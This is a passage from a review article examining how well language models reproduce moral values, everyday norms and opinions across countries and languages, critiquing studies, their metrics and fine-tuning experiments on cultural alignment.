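GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned, usually for about 300 tokens, although the researchers had set Gemini's reasoning allowance to the minimum. The two models that reasoned had higher cross-cultural accuracy (0.27 and 0.33) than the two that didn't (0.24 and 0.23). The models differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to reasoning, and even the higher scores are low.

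Because reasoning helps models recall rare facts, the study can't show how much the models had learned about each society. Eriksson and colleagues write that their analyses don't distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to elicit that knowledge or express it as a number. They did not test newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Moral concern in 48 countries

*EvalMORAAL* (2025) studied values, which are broader than norms. It compared 20 models with the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey of global attitudes, and found that the models matched Western regions more closely than non-Western ones.

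*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' estimates of six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries who rated statements about these values from one to five. The researchers adjusted the results to each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, ten times per question, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

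For each country, they combined the errors on the six values into one distance:

distance = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₆²)

Here e₁ is the difference between the model's estimate and the survey average for the first value, e₂ is the difference for the second, and so on. A model that is wrong by half a point on two values and right on the other four has a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. Dolan reports the largest distances for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

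The errors also differed in direction, which the distance doesn't show. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it elsewhere, such as in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to rate care too high and purity too low. The same pattern appeared with a second questionnaire in 63 countries. The underestimates persisted in nine countries where the researchers questioned both people and models in local languages.

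One explanation for the errors is a lack of text about some societies. A model that has read little about how Moroccans think of purity may rely on what it has learned from Western text, where purity matters less. But this does not easily explain the overestimates for Western countries, about which the models should have read the most.

Another possible explanation is how people fill in questionnaires. People in some countries are more likely to agree with any statement, which raises their scores on every value. A model that didn't allow for this would seem to underestimate their moral concern. As with everyday norms, a large distance may also mean that a country's answers are unusual rather than that models have read little about it.

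Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with more press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. He gave no figure for the link, and countries with more press freedom also tend to be wealthier and Western. Still, the number of documents from a country may not be all that matters, because a country with a censored press may produce a great deal of text that doesn't record what its people think. More such text would not improve a model's estimates and might make them less accurate.

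### Does accuracy follow the amount of web content?

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* tried to relate accuracy to the amount of text directly. Ten models answered the 24 questions of Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. Their answers barely differed between countries, so they appeared most accurate for India, whose scores lie close to the world average. To correct for this, the researchers divided a country's distance from the average by the models' error:

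deviation ratio = average distance between the country's scores and the world average / average distance between the models' scores and the country's scores

Suppose one country's scores lie 8 points from the world average and the models' estimates of them are off by 8 points. The ratio of distance to error is 1. Another country lies 24 points from the average and the estimates are off by 12, so its ratio is 2. The error is larger for the second country, but the estimates reflect some of what distinguishes it from the average.

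A model that gave the world average for every country would have a ratio of exactly 1 everywhere. Anything below 1 is therefore worse than knowing nothing about the country except that it is a country. By this standard, the models failed for 15 of the 20:

| Country | Main language in the study | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 1.99 |
| Germany | German | 1.13 |
| Japan | Japanese | 1.03 |
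| India | Hindi | 1.02 |
| Spain | Spanish | 1.02 |
| Philippines | Tagalog | 0.98 |
| France | French | 0.96 |
| China | Chinese | 0.87 |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 0.76 |
| Tanzania | Swahili | 0.69 |
| Portugal | Portuguese | 0.62 |
| Bangladesh | Bengali | 0.59 |

The other eight countries lie between 0.66 and 0.83. This reading relies on the equation, but in one passage the researchers describe the numerator as the distance from the average to the models' answers rather than to the country's. Under that definition, 1 would be a less meaningful benchmark.

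The researchers report that a country's ratio correlates very strongly with its amount of web content, which they estimate from the share of websites in its main language. They also report a very strong correlation with national income, so the effects of web content and income are hard to separate. They acknowledge that the United States is far above every other country on both the ratio and web content.

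A single extreme case can produce a strong correlation almost by itself. The United States alone accounts for about 71% of the variation in the ratio across the 20 countries, and English has a far larger share of the web than any other language. The published correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between the United States and the other 19 countries.

Some relationship may remain among the other 19 countries. Germany, Japan, Spain and France, whose languages are common online, rank near the top, while Bangladesh, Pakistan and Tanzania rank near the bottom. But India and the Philippines rank far above Portugal, even though the web has much more Portuguese than Hindi or Tagalog. Russia, at 0.77, ranks below Iran and Egypt.

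Some of these exceptions may come from the proxy instead of the models. Indians and Filipinos write a great deal in English, which is counted toward the United States, and most text in Portuguese comes from Brazil. If so, the link with web content could be stronger than the language shares indicate, but its strength can't be established from 19 countries and such a rough proxy.

Coming from a particular country doesn't seem to make a model match that country better. Half of the ten models were Chinese, and these matched the United States better than they matched China. They also matched the United States better than the American models did.

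### A Chinese model far from Chinese opinion

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found a similar mismatch in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that handles Chinese well. They took 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, and had models state what percentage of people would choose each option. The score for a question is

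score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the country's. Suppose that a question has four options. The model splits its answers equally between the first and second, while people split theirs equally between the second and third. Answers have to move one step on average, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

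When DeepSeek-R1 was asked in English without a named country, its answers were closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). China scored 0.817, among the six lowest. Liu and colleagues suggest that models match the United States and Chile because so much online text is in English and Spanish.

DeepSeek-R1 matched China poorly, but Mongolia and Slovakia were among the countries it matched best. These results can be explained by how typical each country's opinions are. In the survey, Chinese answers differ from those of most other countries, so any model whose answers lie near the international average will match China poorly. The amount of text is a poorer explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 was presumably trained on more text about China than about Mongolia or Slovakia.

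Liu and colleagues checked for this by scoring the average of all the human answers against each country, as if it were another model. This average did better than DeepSeek-R1 for Mongolia, Slovakia and Chile, so the model's high scores there are not evidence that it knows those countries especially well. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the average for the United States and better for some other developed countries. For most countries, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya, DeepSeek-R1 did worse. A Western advantage therefore remains after roughly adjusting for how atypical each country's answers are, whereas most of the development gap in everyday norms does not.

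This advantage concerns the opinions a model gives by default, not its ability to estimate the opinions of a named country. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.863 when the English prompt told it to answer as someone from China, and to 0.883 when the prompt was also in Chinese. The corresponding changes raised its score for Germany from 0.854 to 0.905. The model had evidently learned more about Chinese opinion than its default answers reflected, though its estimates for Germany were still slightly more accurate.

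## Does moral alignment fall in low-resource languages?

DeepSeek-R1's answers came closer to Chinese opinion when the prompt was in Chinese, but there is a great deal of Chinese text online. A model has less material for learning a low-resource language, one with little digital text, and its speakers' norms, so we would expect its moral judgments in that language to match theirs less well. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, carries over less well to such languages. The findings of the two most relevant studies on moral judgments seem to conflict.

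### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared the choices of 19 language models with the Moral Machine data, which records about 40 million choices by website visitors on whom a self-driving car should spare. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to translate them into more than 100 other languages. They gave the models each dilemma twice, swapping the order of the two options.

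They summarised a model's choices in each language as six preferences. Each is the share of cases in which the model spares the first group over the second:

- **Species:** humans over pets.
- **Number:** more lives over fewer.
- **Age:** younger people over older ones.
- **Gender:** women over men.
- **Fitness:** fitter people, such as athletes, over less fit ones.
- **Status:** people of higher social status, such as executives, over those of lower status, such as homeless people.

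The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six preferences and people's, calculated with the formula that *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* used for errors on six moral values. It can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). The models' average scores across languages, weighted by number of speakers, ranged from 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.45 for GPT-4o mini.

For each model, Jin and colleagues then correlated the misalignment in each language with its number of speakers. The 19 correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. The larger Llama 3.1 scored 0.58 in both English and Icelandic and 0.54 in both Arabic and Bosnian. Its score in Luxembourgish, 0.37, was slightly better than in Chinese. Jin and colleagues concluded that there is no significant inequality between languages.

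### Why the test could miss a gap

The number of speakers is a poor proxy for the amount of training text. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers but relatively little web text. The correlation also uses the raw number of speakers, although the rule for facts predicts a logarithmic relationship. As a result, a few languages with very many speakers, such as Chinese and Hindi, dominate the correlation.

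Matching languages to people was also difficult because the Moral Machine data are grouped by country. The study's list of national languages assigns English, Hausa and Yoruba to Nigeria, but the preferences of Nigerian website visitors are a poor guide to how Hausa and Yoruba speakers differ. The 107 languages also include Latin and Esperanto, which aren't the everyday language of any country.

Machine translation adds more uncertainty. Online raters checked translations in only 44 languages, often with one person per language. Most languages got at least 3 out of 5, but Amharic got 2.0 and Polish 2.3. The raters weren't very reliable either, since they gave the untranslated English text only 4.5.

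The dilemmas also require little vocabulary. The 460 English versions use just 61 different words in total, so a model that can recognise "girl", "dog" and "executive" in Yoruba can answer many of them. Some of the choices are also widely shared, such as sparing people over pets or five lives over one. A model could learn these preferences from English text and apply them in every language, as we would expect if models infer rare norms from common ones.

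The score can also make a confused model look well aligned. The table compares two imaginary models against invented human preferences. One model always chooses by coin toss, and the other always makes the choice that most people prefer.

| Preference | People | Coin toss | Always the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| More lives over fewer | 75% | 50% | 100% |
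| Younger over older | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Higher status over lower | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| Fitter over less fit | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Women over men | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| **Misalignment** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The coin-tosser scores better although it has learned nothing about people's preferences. A model that always picks the first option would also get 0.50, because every dilemma appears in both orders. Poor command of a language could therefore leave the score unchanged or even improve it. In the results, the worst-scoring models had the most extreme preferences. GPT-4o mini, for example, always spared humans over pets.

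When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the larger Llama 3.1's answers, one group of 24 stood out because the model didn't always spare humans over pets. Most of these are low-resource languages, such as Hausa, Maori and Yoruba, but Dutch is also included. The researchers interpret the result as the model valuing animals more in these languages, but it may have misunderstood more of the dilemmas.

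This model kept the same choice 95% of the time when the researchers swapped the options, so it can't have been guessing very often overall. But that figure is a single average, and the model's answers could be less stable in some languages.

### Six languages, very different scores

*One Model, Many Morals* suggests the opposite. Its 2026 version tested 13 open models, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 194 moral dilemmas in each of six languages. The models chose between two actions in each dilemma, and the correct answer was the one most annotators in that language had chosen. The table shows the results alongside the larger Llama 3.1's misalignment scores from the trolley study.

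| Language | Misalignment on trolley problems (lower is better) | Weighted F1 on dilemmas (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Russian | – | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.51 | 0.32 |

Hindi does better than English in the first column and far worse in the second. The amount of web text may explain the second column, since English has by far the most and Hindi very little, but six languages are too few to test this. The number of speakers can't explain it, because all six languages have hundreds of millions and Hindi has more than Russian.

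The F1 score for one option combines precision (P), the proportion of the model's choices of that option that were correct, and recall (R), the proportion of dilemmas with that correct answer that the model got right.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two options, weighting each by how often that option is correct. Suppose each option is correct half the time, and a model always chooses the first. Its precision for that option is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Its F1 for the other option is 0, so the weighted average is 0.33, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing.

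Hindi's 0.32 is therefore the score one would expect from always giving the same answer, and is well below what guessing would produce. Ignorance of Hindi speakers' norms alone wouldn't produce such a low score. Models may have favoured one option regardless of the dilemma, or given replies that the scoring software couldn't read. Either failure would lower scores much less, or not at all, in the trolley study, so the same weakness in Hindi could produce a low score on one test and an ordinary score on the other.

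### Norms, language or labels?

*One Model, Many Morals* argues that translation can't explain the gap because both the dilemmas and the judgments are native to each language. But according to *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025), which introduced the dilemmas, only the judgments come from speakers of each language. A Llama model wrote 144 of the 194 dilemmas, starting from 16 scenarios in established psychological tests. The other 50 are moral questions from Reddit, rephrased by a Llama model. Kumar and Jurgens then machine-translated the English texts into the other five languages and checked the translations by hand.

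Some errors look like failures of comprehension. In a translated dilemma from another of the study's tests, someone stops exercising with their trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. This explanation is reasonable according to the English labels, and one model agreed when tested in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic, the model called the decision unreasonable, arguing that the trainer could no longer train effectively and that continuing with her was therefore pointless. That argument supports stopping, so the model seems to have lost track of the question rather than applied an Arab norm. In Hindi, it gave no readable answer.

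Larger models don't always close the gap. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, scores in Arabic and Hindi rose especially strongly between the smallest and largest versions. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the largest version did worse in both languages than some smaller ones. Alibaba and Google advertise support for all six languages in these models.

The Russian results suggest a different problem. Much of the gap between the English and Russian scores probably arose because the annotators chose differently in the two languages, while the models gave Russian speakers nearly the same advice as English speakers. On these dilemmas, models gave different answers in English and Russian at most 13% of the time. If the correct answers had been the same in both languages, the share a model got right could have differed by no more than 13 percentage points, but the F1 scores differ by 18 points. F1 isn't quite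 the same as the share of correct answers, and unreadable replies could account for some of the difference.

This could be a real difference in norms that the models failed to follow, but the labels are also noisy. Each label is the majority answer of only three people, whom Kumar and Jurgens recruited through the online research platform Prolific. If 60% of a population prefers one action, a panel of three will favor it about 65% of the time, and two panels from that population will disagree about 46% of the time. If 80% prefer it, two panels will still disagree about 19% of the time. Even a perfect model would therefore score lower in a language whose speakers are more divided.

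With 194 dilemmas, each score is also uncertain by about 0.07 either way, so Spanish, Chinese and Russian are hard to rank. This uncertainty is far too small to account for the gap between English and Hindi.

For another test, *One Model, Many Morals* translated Chinese dilemmas and judgments into the other languages. Models did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Using the annotators' own language evidently didn't help models reproduce their judgments.

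To separate these explanations, researchers could ask a model in English what most Hindi speakers would choose, and compare its answers with the same Hindi labels. A large improvement would point to weak Hindi or a missing cue, and simple comprehension questions in Hindi could tell those apart. If the score stayed low, researchers could ask a second panel of Hindi speakers to predict the first panel's choices. Missing knowledge of norms would be the likely cause only if the second panel predicted those choices much better than the model did.

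### Does better language ability bring better alignment?

If poor command of a language were the main obstacle, models should match a society's values better as they become more fluent in its language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three Google Gemma models and three OpenAI models. None of these languages is low-resource in the usual sense, so the study tests the effect of fluency rather than of scarce training text.

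The researchers asked each model to imagine a survey of random people on a topic and write their replies. The prompts never named a country, so only their language hinted at one. Another model classified the replies as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour of each topic with results from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

Gemma models with better language ability matched people's values more closely in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models did worse. But each family had only three models, so it is hard to separate the effect of language ability from everything else that changed between versions.

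The stability of a model's answers predicted alignment better than its language ability did. Part of this is a statistical necessity. If c is the correlation between a model's answers on two separate occasions, the highest correlation one can expect between its answers and perfectly measured human values is

maximum correlation = √c

With c = 0.25, even a model whose average answers matched people's values perfectly would score only about 0.5. The best models in the study scored around 0.4. A low score in a particular language may therefore reflect inconsistent answers as much as values that differ from people's.

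Models also didn't always use the language as a cue to cultural values, even when they were fluent in it. In Dutch, five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones. Three of the six did the same in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) also treats fluency and cultural alignment as distinct abilities.

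### Models built for India

Several developers have trained models for Indian users. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these with six general models. With ordinary English prompts, every Indian model was farther from the average Indian than the average American was on the map of values that Tao and colleagues also used.

They also selected 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and measured which country each model's answers resembled more:

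tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

A tilt of 1 means a model leans as far as possible towards Indian answers, and −1 means it leans as far as possible towards American ones. Dividing by the difference between the two countries' answers makes questions comparable, since a model can't lean far towards either country on questions where the two nearly agree. No model leaned significantly towards India with ordinary prompts. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters, scored about −0.22. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, it put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which 63% of Americans but only 17% of Indians chose. Giving the Indian models the questions and instructions in Hindi raised their tilt by only 0.06 on average.

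Comparing Indian models with the general models they grew out of gives a better idea of what the extra training did. These are the percentages of correct answers to 46 questions about Indian culture and 20 about American culture:

| General model → Indian model | Indian questions | American questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
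| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the Indian questions, and its gain was small. On etiquette stories that named India, Sarvam-M got 35% right, hardly better than chance, while the Mistral model it was built from got 61%. In one story, a guest passes the salt with her left hand. The Mistral model correctly classified this as unacceptable in India, but Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable.

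There were only 29 Indian stories. The researchers repeated each one 30 times, which makes a model's score on those stories more precise but doesn't make the stories more representative. The general models' developers had also given them instruction training, whereas the Indian developers often started from versions without it. Some of the decline may therefore reflect weaker instruction training rather than lost knowledge of India. Gajendra also got worse on American questions, as one would expect if its abilities had declined overall.

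Agarwal and colleagues suspect a lack of Indian text, especially in pretraining. The developers of three of the Indian models had machine-translated English instruction data into Indian languages. A guide to American table manners still describes American manners after it is translated into Hindi. More Hindi text therefore doesn't necessarily mean more text about Indian norms, and counting training text by language wouldn't show how much of it covers those norms.

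The problem also appeared in ordinary use, when 115 Indians wrote short texts, most of them with a model's suggestions. One participant chose India's Independence Day as their favourite festival, and Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. When the researchers told the model that the user was Indian, its first suggestions were always Indian foods, festivals and people, but its descriptions were still clichéd, such as "spices that tell a story".

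### How sharing facts can suppress local answers

Developers want a model that learns a fact in English to be able to state it in Korean. One way is to make the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation more alike, which researchers call cross-lingual alignment. This suits questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as how much of the human body is water. But "What is the emergency number?" should get different answers in different countries, and a model that treats every translation as the same question may always reply "911".

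Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured this trade-off in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. One of the four methods they tested adds a training objective for the middle of the network:

loss = −log( exp(cos(s, t)) / Σ exp(cos(s, b)) )

- s is the model's average internal activity for a sentence.
- t is its activity for the translation of that sentence.
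- b stands for each candidate sentence in the same batch of training examples, and the sum runs over all of them.
- cos measures how closely two patterns of activity point in the same direction, from −1 to 1.

Lowering the loss during training brings translations together and pushes unrelated sentences apart. The formula does not distinguish a question about the human body from one about local customs.

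The researchers used academic questions to measure how well knowledge transferred between languages. To measure local knowledge, they removed the country's name from *BLEnD*'s questions about everyday habits, so the model had to infer the country from the language. They tested Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

On average, all four methods improved the academic scores and lowered the local ones. The method with the formula above raised academic accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Another method, which trains a model to prefer answers in the language of the question, raised academic accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy on local questions by 3.4 points, the largest drop. As training progressed, the models chose answers from Britain or the United States more often when asked in other languages.

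Han and colleagues used steering vectors like those developed by Veselovsky and colleagues, which shift a model's answers towards the user's own society. On a model trained with translated instructions, this raised accuracy on local questions from 46.9% to 48.1%. Steering towards English worked best around layer 20 of 48, and steering towards local answers worked best around layer 28. Doing both at once improved both kinds of answer, although models with the strongest alignment training didn't fully recover. These results fit the view that part of the lost local knowledge is still in the models but doesn't appear in their answers.

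The same mechanism could explain why models gave nearly the same moral advice in English and Russian, but nobody has tested that directly. The local questions tested habits rather than norms, and the losses were only a few points. Shared representations can also help with culture. For example, Zhang, Liao and Feng's small model used knowledge from Tibetan text to answer questions in English. But shared representations do harm when a model gives one society's answer to a question about another.

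### When language stands for culture

Han and colleagues counted a Spanish answer as correct if it fitted Spain, so a model that answered for Mexico would have lost points for a sensible guess. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this problem by sorting cultures by region and asking every question in English. It does this because one language can serve several cultures, one culture can use several languages, and a model's weak command of a language can hide how well it matches the culture.

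A language is a good stand-in for a society when most of the society's members write in it and few other people do, which is nearly true of Danish and Icelandic. A prompt in Danish probably comes from a Dane, and Danes write most Danish text, so a low score in Danish is at least relevant to Denmark. But the text must also be original rather than translated, and the model must use the language as a cue to the society, which half of the models in Rystrøm and colleagues' study apparently did not do.

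English, Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese are each used in many societies, so the language alone doesn't identify the society. In the 90-society study, prompting in local languages changed models' ratings more than it improved them. Indians write in many languages, including English, so a score for Hindi leaves out most of what Tamil speakers have written. When an Indian asks for advice in English, the language doesn't indicate where they live.

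The host in Jakarta falls in between. A question in Indonesian almost certainly comes from an Indonesian, which is good reason for a model's answer not to assume American customs for opening presents. But hundreds of ethnic groups share Indonesian as a common language, so the host's family could be Javanese, Batak or Balinese, and the language alone isn't enough to tell which.

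## Does training on more examples of a norm fix the gap?

If models do badly on Indonesian gift-giving because their training text contains little about it, training them on more text about it should help. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning an existing model, which takes far less compute than pretraining a new one. Several teams have tried this, though mostly to build better models rather than to find out why the old ones fail.

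A model may score higher after fine-tuning because it has encoded a norm it lacked before. But it may also have learned to use norms it had already encoded, or just to answer in the form the test requires. These last two have little to do with how often a norm appears in pretraining, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that examples were lacking.

### Teaching GPT-2 the World Values Survey

Ramezani and Xu worked mostly with models that complete text instead of answering questions, so they scored norms by comparing sentence endings. They gave a model a sentence such as "In Turkey getting a divorce is right" and the same sentence ending in "wrong", and compared the probabilities of the last words:

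score = log( P(approving word) / P(disapproving word) )

If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.02 and "wrong" 0.01, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and a positive score counts as approval. They averaged the scores from five pairs of judgments. One pair was "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", which end in the same word, so its score only compares the probabilities the model gives "justifiable" after "always" and after "never".

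They then fine-tuned the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on answers from the World Values Survey about 19 moral topics in 55 countries. They turned each answer into a sentence, such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable". Each country-topic pair in the training set had 100 sentences. The researchers held some pairs back and correlated the model's scores for them with the survey averages. The last column shows the fine-tuned model's correlation with English speakers' ratings of 100 moral statements, which was 0.80 before fine-tuning.

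| Held back from training | Correlation before | Correlation after | English speakers' norms, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 0.271 | 0.832 | 0.71 |
| 11 countries | 0.225 | 0.759 | 0.72 |
| 4 topics | 0.286 | 0.508 | 0.70 |

In the second row, GPT-2's estimates for the 11 countries improved almost as much as its estimates for random combinations, even though it got no survey answers from those countries. Most of this improvement probably came from what countries have in common, so it is weak evidence that training would help societies with little text. The correlation pools all topics and countries, and people nearly everywhere condemn terrorism more than divorce. A model that learned one average rating per topic would therefore do well even in a country it had no answers from. That would not work for topics held back from training, and there the correlation reached only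 0.508. (It reached 0.733 with a smaller survey by the Pew Research Center, but on just two held-back topics.)

The fine-tuning data also contained roughly equal amounts of text for Western and non-Western countries. GPT-2's estimates improved for both groups but remained better for Western countries. The remaining gap may come from what GPT-2 learned in pretraining, or non-Western answers may be harder to predict.

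However, the training made the model match English speakers' norms less closely. Answers from around the world may have displaced some of what it had learned about those norms. The training also repeated a single sentence pattern many times, which could have harmed such a small model's other estimates whatever the sentences were about.

### Fifty questions in a thousand wordings

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) used much less survey data in *CultureLLM*. They chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey, had GPT-4 paraphrase them, and paired each paraphrase with the average answer from one of nine cultures. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on these pairs cost about six dollars per culture. The fine-tuned models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average across 59 test sets.

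Li and colleagues also tried adding 0, 100, 500 or 1,000 paraphrases to the original 50 questions. Scores on most tasks rose with up to 500 paraphrases, but scores on all tasks fell at 1,000. They suspect overfitting, meaning that the model learned the training examples too closely. The quality of the paraphrases may also have dropped. One of their samples changes the goal of making one's parents proud into bringing "vanity" to them.

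The number of opinions stayed at 50 and only the number of wordings changed, so this isn't a learning curve for norms. The tests are also very different from the training data. Most involve judging whether a message is offensive, hateful or spam, and knowing whether people in Jordan and Iraq prefer male political leaders is little help in recognising Arabic spam. The gain more likely arose because GPT-3.5 often gave noncommittal answers, whereas the fine-tuned models usually gave clear ones.

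In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to newer open models and examined their replies. Before fine-tuning, about a fifth of the replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were unusable. Training on survey data cut this to 15% for the base version and 11% for the instruction-trained version. The base version's score on offensive language rose from 23.8 to 27.2, but the instruction-trained version's fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The researchers conclude that the survey data made the models better at following instructions without necessarily improving their grasp of cultural values.

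They then added two other kinds of text, Wikipedia articles about each culture and the etiquette stories from *NormAd*. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each of ten cultures, and tested every adapter on every culture's messages. Their measure of distinctiveness is

distinctiveness = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter / score of the best adapter for that culture)

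If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean messages and the Turkish one scores 40, Korea contributes 30/40, or 0.75. The table lists distinctiveness first, then the score on offensive language.

| Model | Survey only | Survey and stories | Survey, stories and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 / 29.6 | 0.89 / 40.9 | 0.76 / 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 / 39.2 | 0.83 / 40.0 | 0.73 / 37.9 |
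| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 / 48.1 | 0.94 / 47.7 | 0.86 / 44.1 |

Adding stories about how people behave raised distinctiveness in all three models, but also adding Wikipedia articles lowered it. So the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount. Stories may help because they show norms, whereas survey answers mostly express values.

The measure is seriously flawed, however, because ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1, with each tying for best on its own culture. Qwen's 0.94 could therefore mean that its adapters suit their cultures well or that they barely differ. The score on offensive language is easier to interpret, and only Llama's improved much.

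After training on the stories alone, Gemma also did poorly on a general-knowledge test, scoring 8%, compared with 55% after training on stories and survey answers together. It had more likely stopped answering properly than forgotten the facts, because 8% is roughly what a model would get by choosing the same letter every time.

### The same examples with labels attached

Sahu and colleagues, who measured how little cultural content post-training data has, tested two ways of making better use of it. They translated 50,000 English prompts from an instruction dataset into 66 other languages, which gave about 3.1 million examples. They used Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters.

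In the first experiment, the researchers further trained the finished version of Tiny Aya on only the 474,800 examples that their labelling model had classed as cultural. In the second, they trained the base version on all 3.1 million examples, once without labels and once with them. The labels gave the type of cultural content, the place, the subject, the task and the language, and appeared after the prompt and again before the answer. The researchers left out many of the labels at random so that the model wouldn't depend on seeing them in a prompt.

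| Test | Finished model | Change after cultural training | Base model trained without labels | Change with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etiquette (*NormAd*) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| Everyday habits (*BLEnD*) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| Stereotypes | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |

The first experiment is a weak test of whether more examples help. Its 474,800 examples cover 67 languages but only about 7,000 different prompts, all originally in English, and probably few of these prompts concerned norms. The loss in mathematics is probably due to what the selection left out.

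The labels in the second experiment added no examples, yet the model's etiquette score rose 8 points. This suggests that a shortage of examples was not all that held the model back. It had encoded more about norms than it was using, and practice in identifying the place and the type of question helped it use them. The same labels did not improve its score on everyday habits, as one would expect if the model had never encoded facts such as what Ethiopians usually eat for breakfast. On this reading, small models fail on norms because they don't recall what they have encoded, whereas they fail on facts because they never encoded them.

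The detailed results don't support so neat a conclusion. Sahu and colleagues gave the etiquette test in four ways, and the 8-point rise occurred in only one of them:

| Prompts | Reasoning first? | Change with labels | Change after cultural training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many languages | No | +8.0 | +0.2 |
| Many languages | Yes | −3.9 | +0.4 |
| English | No | +2.8 | +3.4 |
| English | Yes | −3.7 | +1.2 |

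Averaged over the four, labels added 0.8 points and the supposedly ineffective cultural training added 1.3. Labels and reasoning may help in the same way. That would explain why labels help only when the model answers without reasoning first, but not why they lower its score when it does reason.

Another pair of models was trained only on the English examples. The one without labels scored between 46% and 50% in every world region when it answered immediately, as if it gave nearly every story the same answer. When it reasoned first, it scored 67% to 69% overall, so it had evidently learned enough to judge many of the stories. Labels raised the score for immediate answers to between 60% and 64%. They seem to have helped the model use what it had learned, which may have little to do with any particular culture.

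The contrast with everyday habits is also hard to interpret. The etiquette test offers fixed answers, while the model had to write its own answers about habits, so any improvement in choosing between options would raise only the etiquette score. The instructions for the labelling model included examples from the etiquette and stereotype tests, the two tests on which labels helped most, so the labels may have suited those kinds of question especially well.

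Finally, each figure comes from a single training run of one small model. A one-point drop could easily be chance, and a model with 3.35 billion parameters has probably learned far fewer facts about everyday life than a leading model. Repeating the experiment with several model sizes, several runs at each size, and the same answer format for norms and facts would show whether the two respond differently.

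### Norms the generator had not seen

*NORMCRAFT*, published in November 2026, trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to state the norm that applies to a situation. A second model, which is left unchanged, then uses that statement to answer the user.

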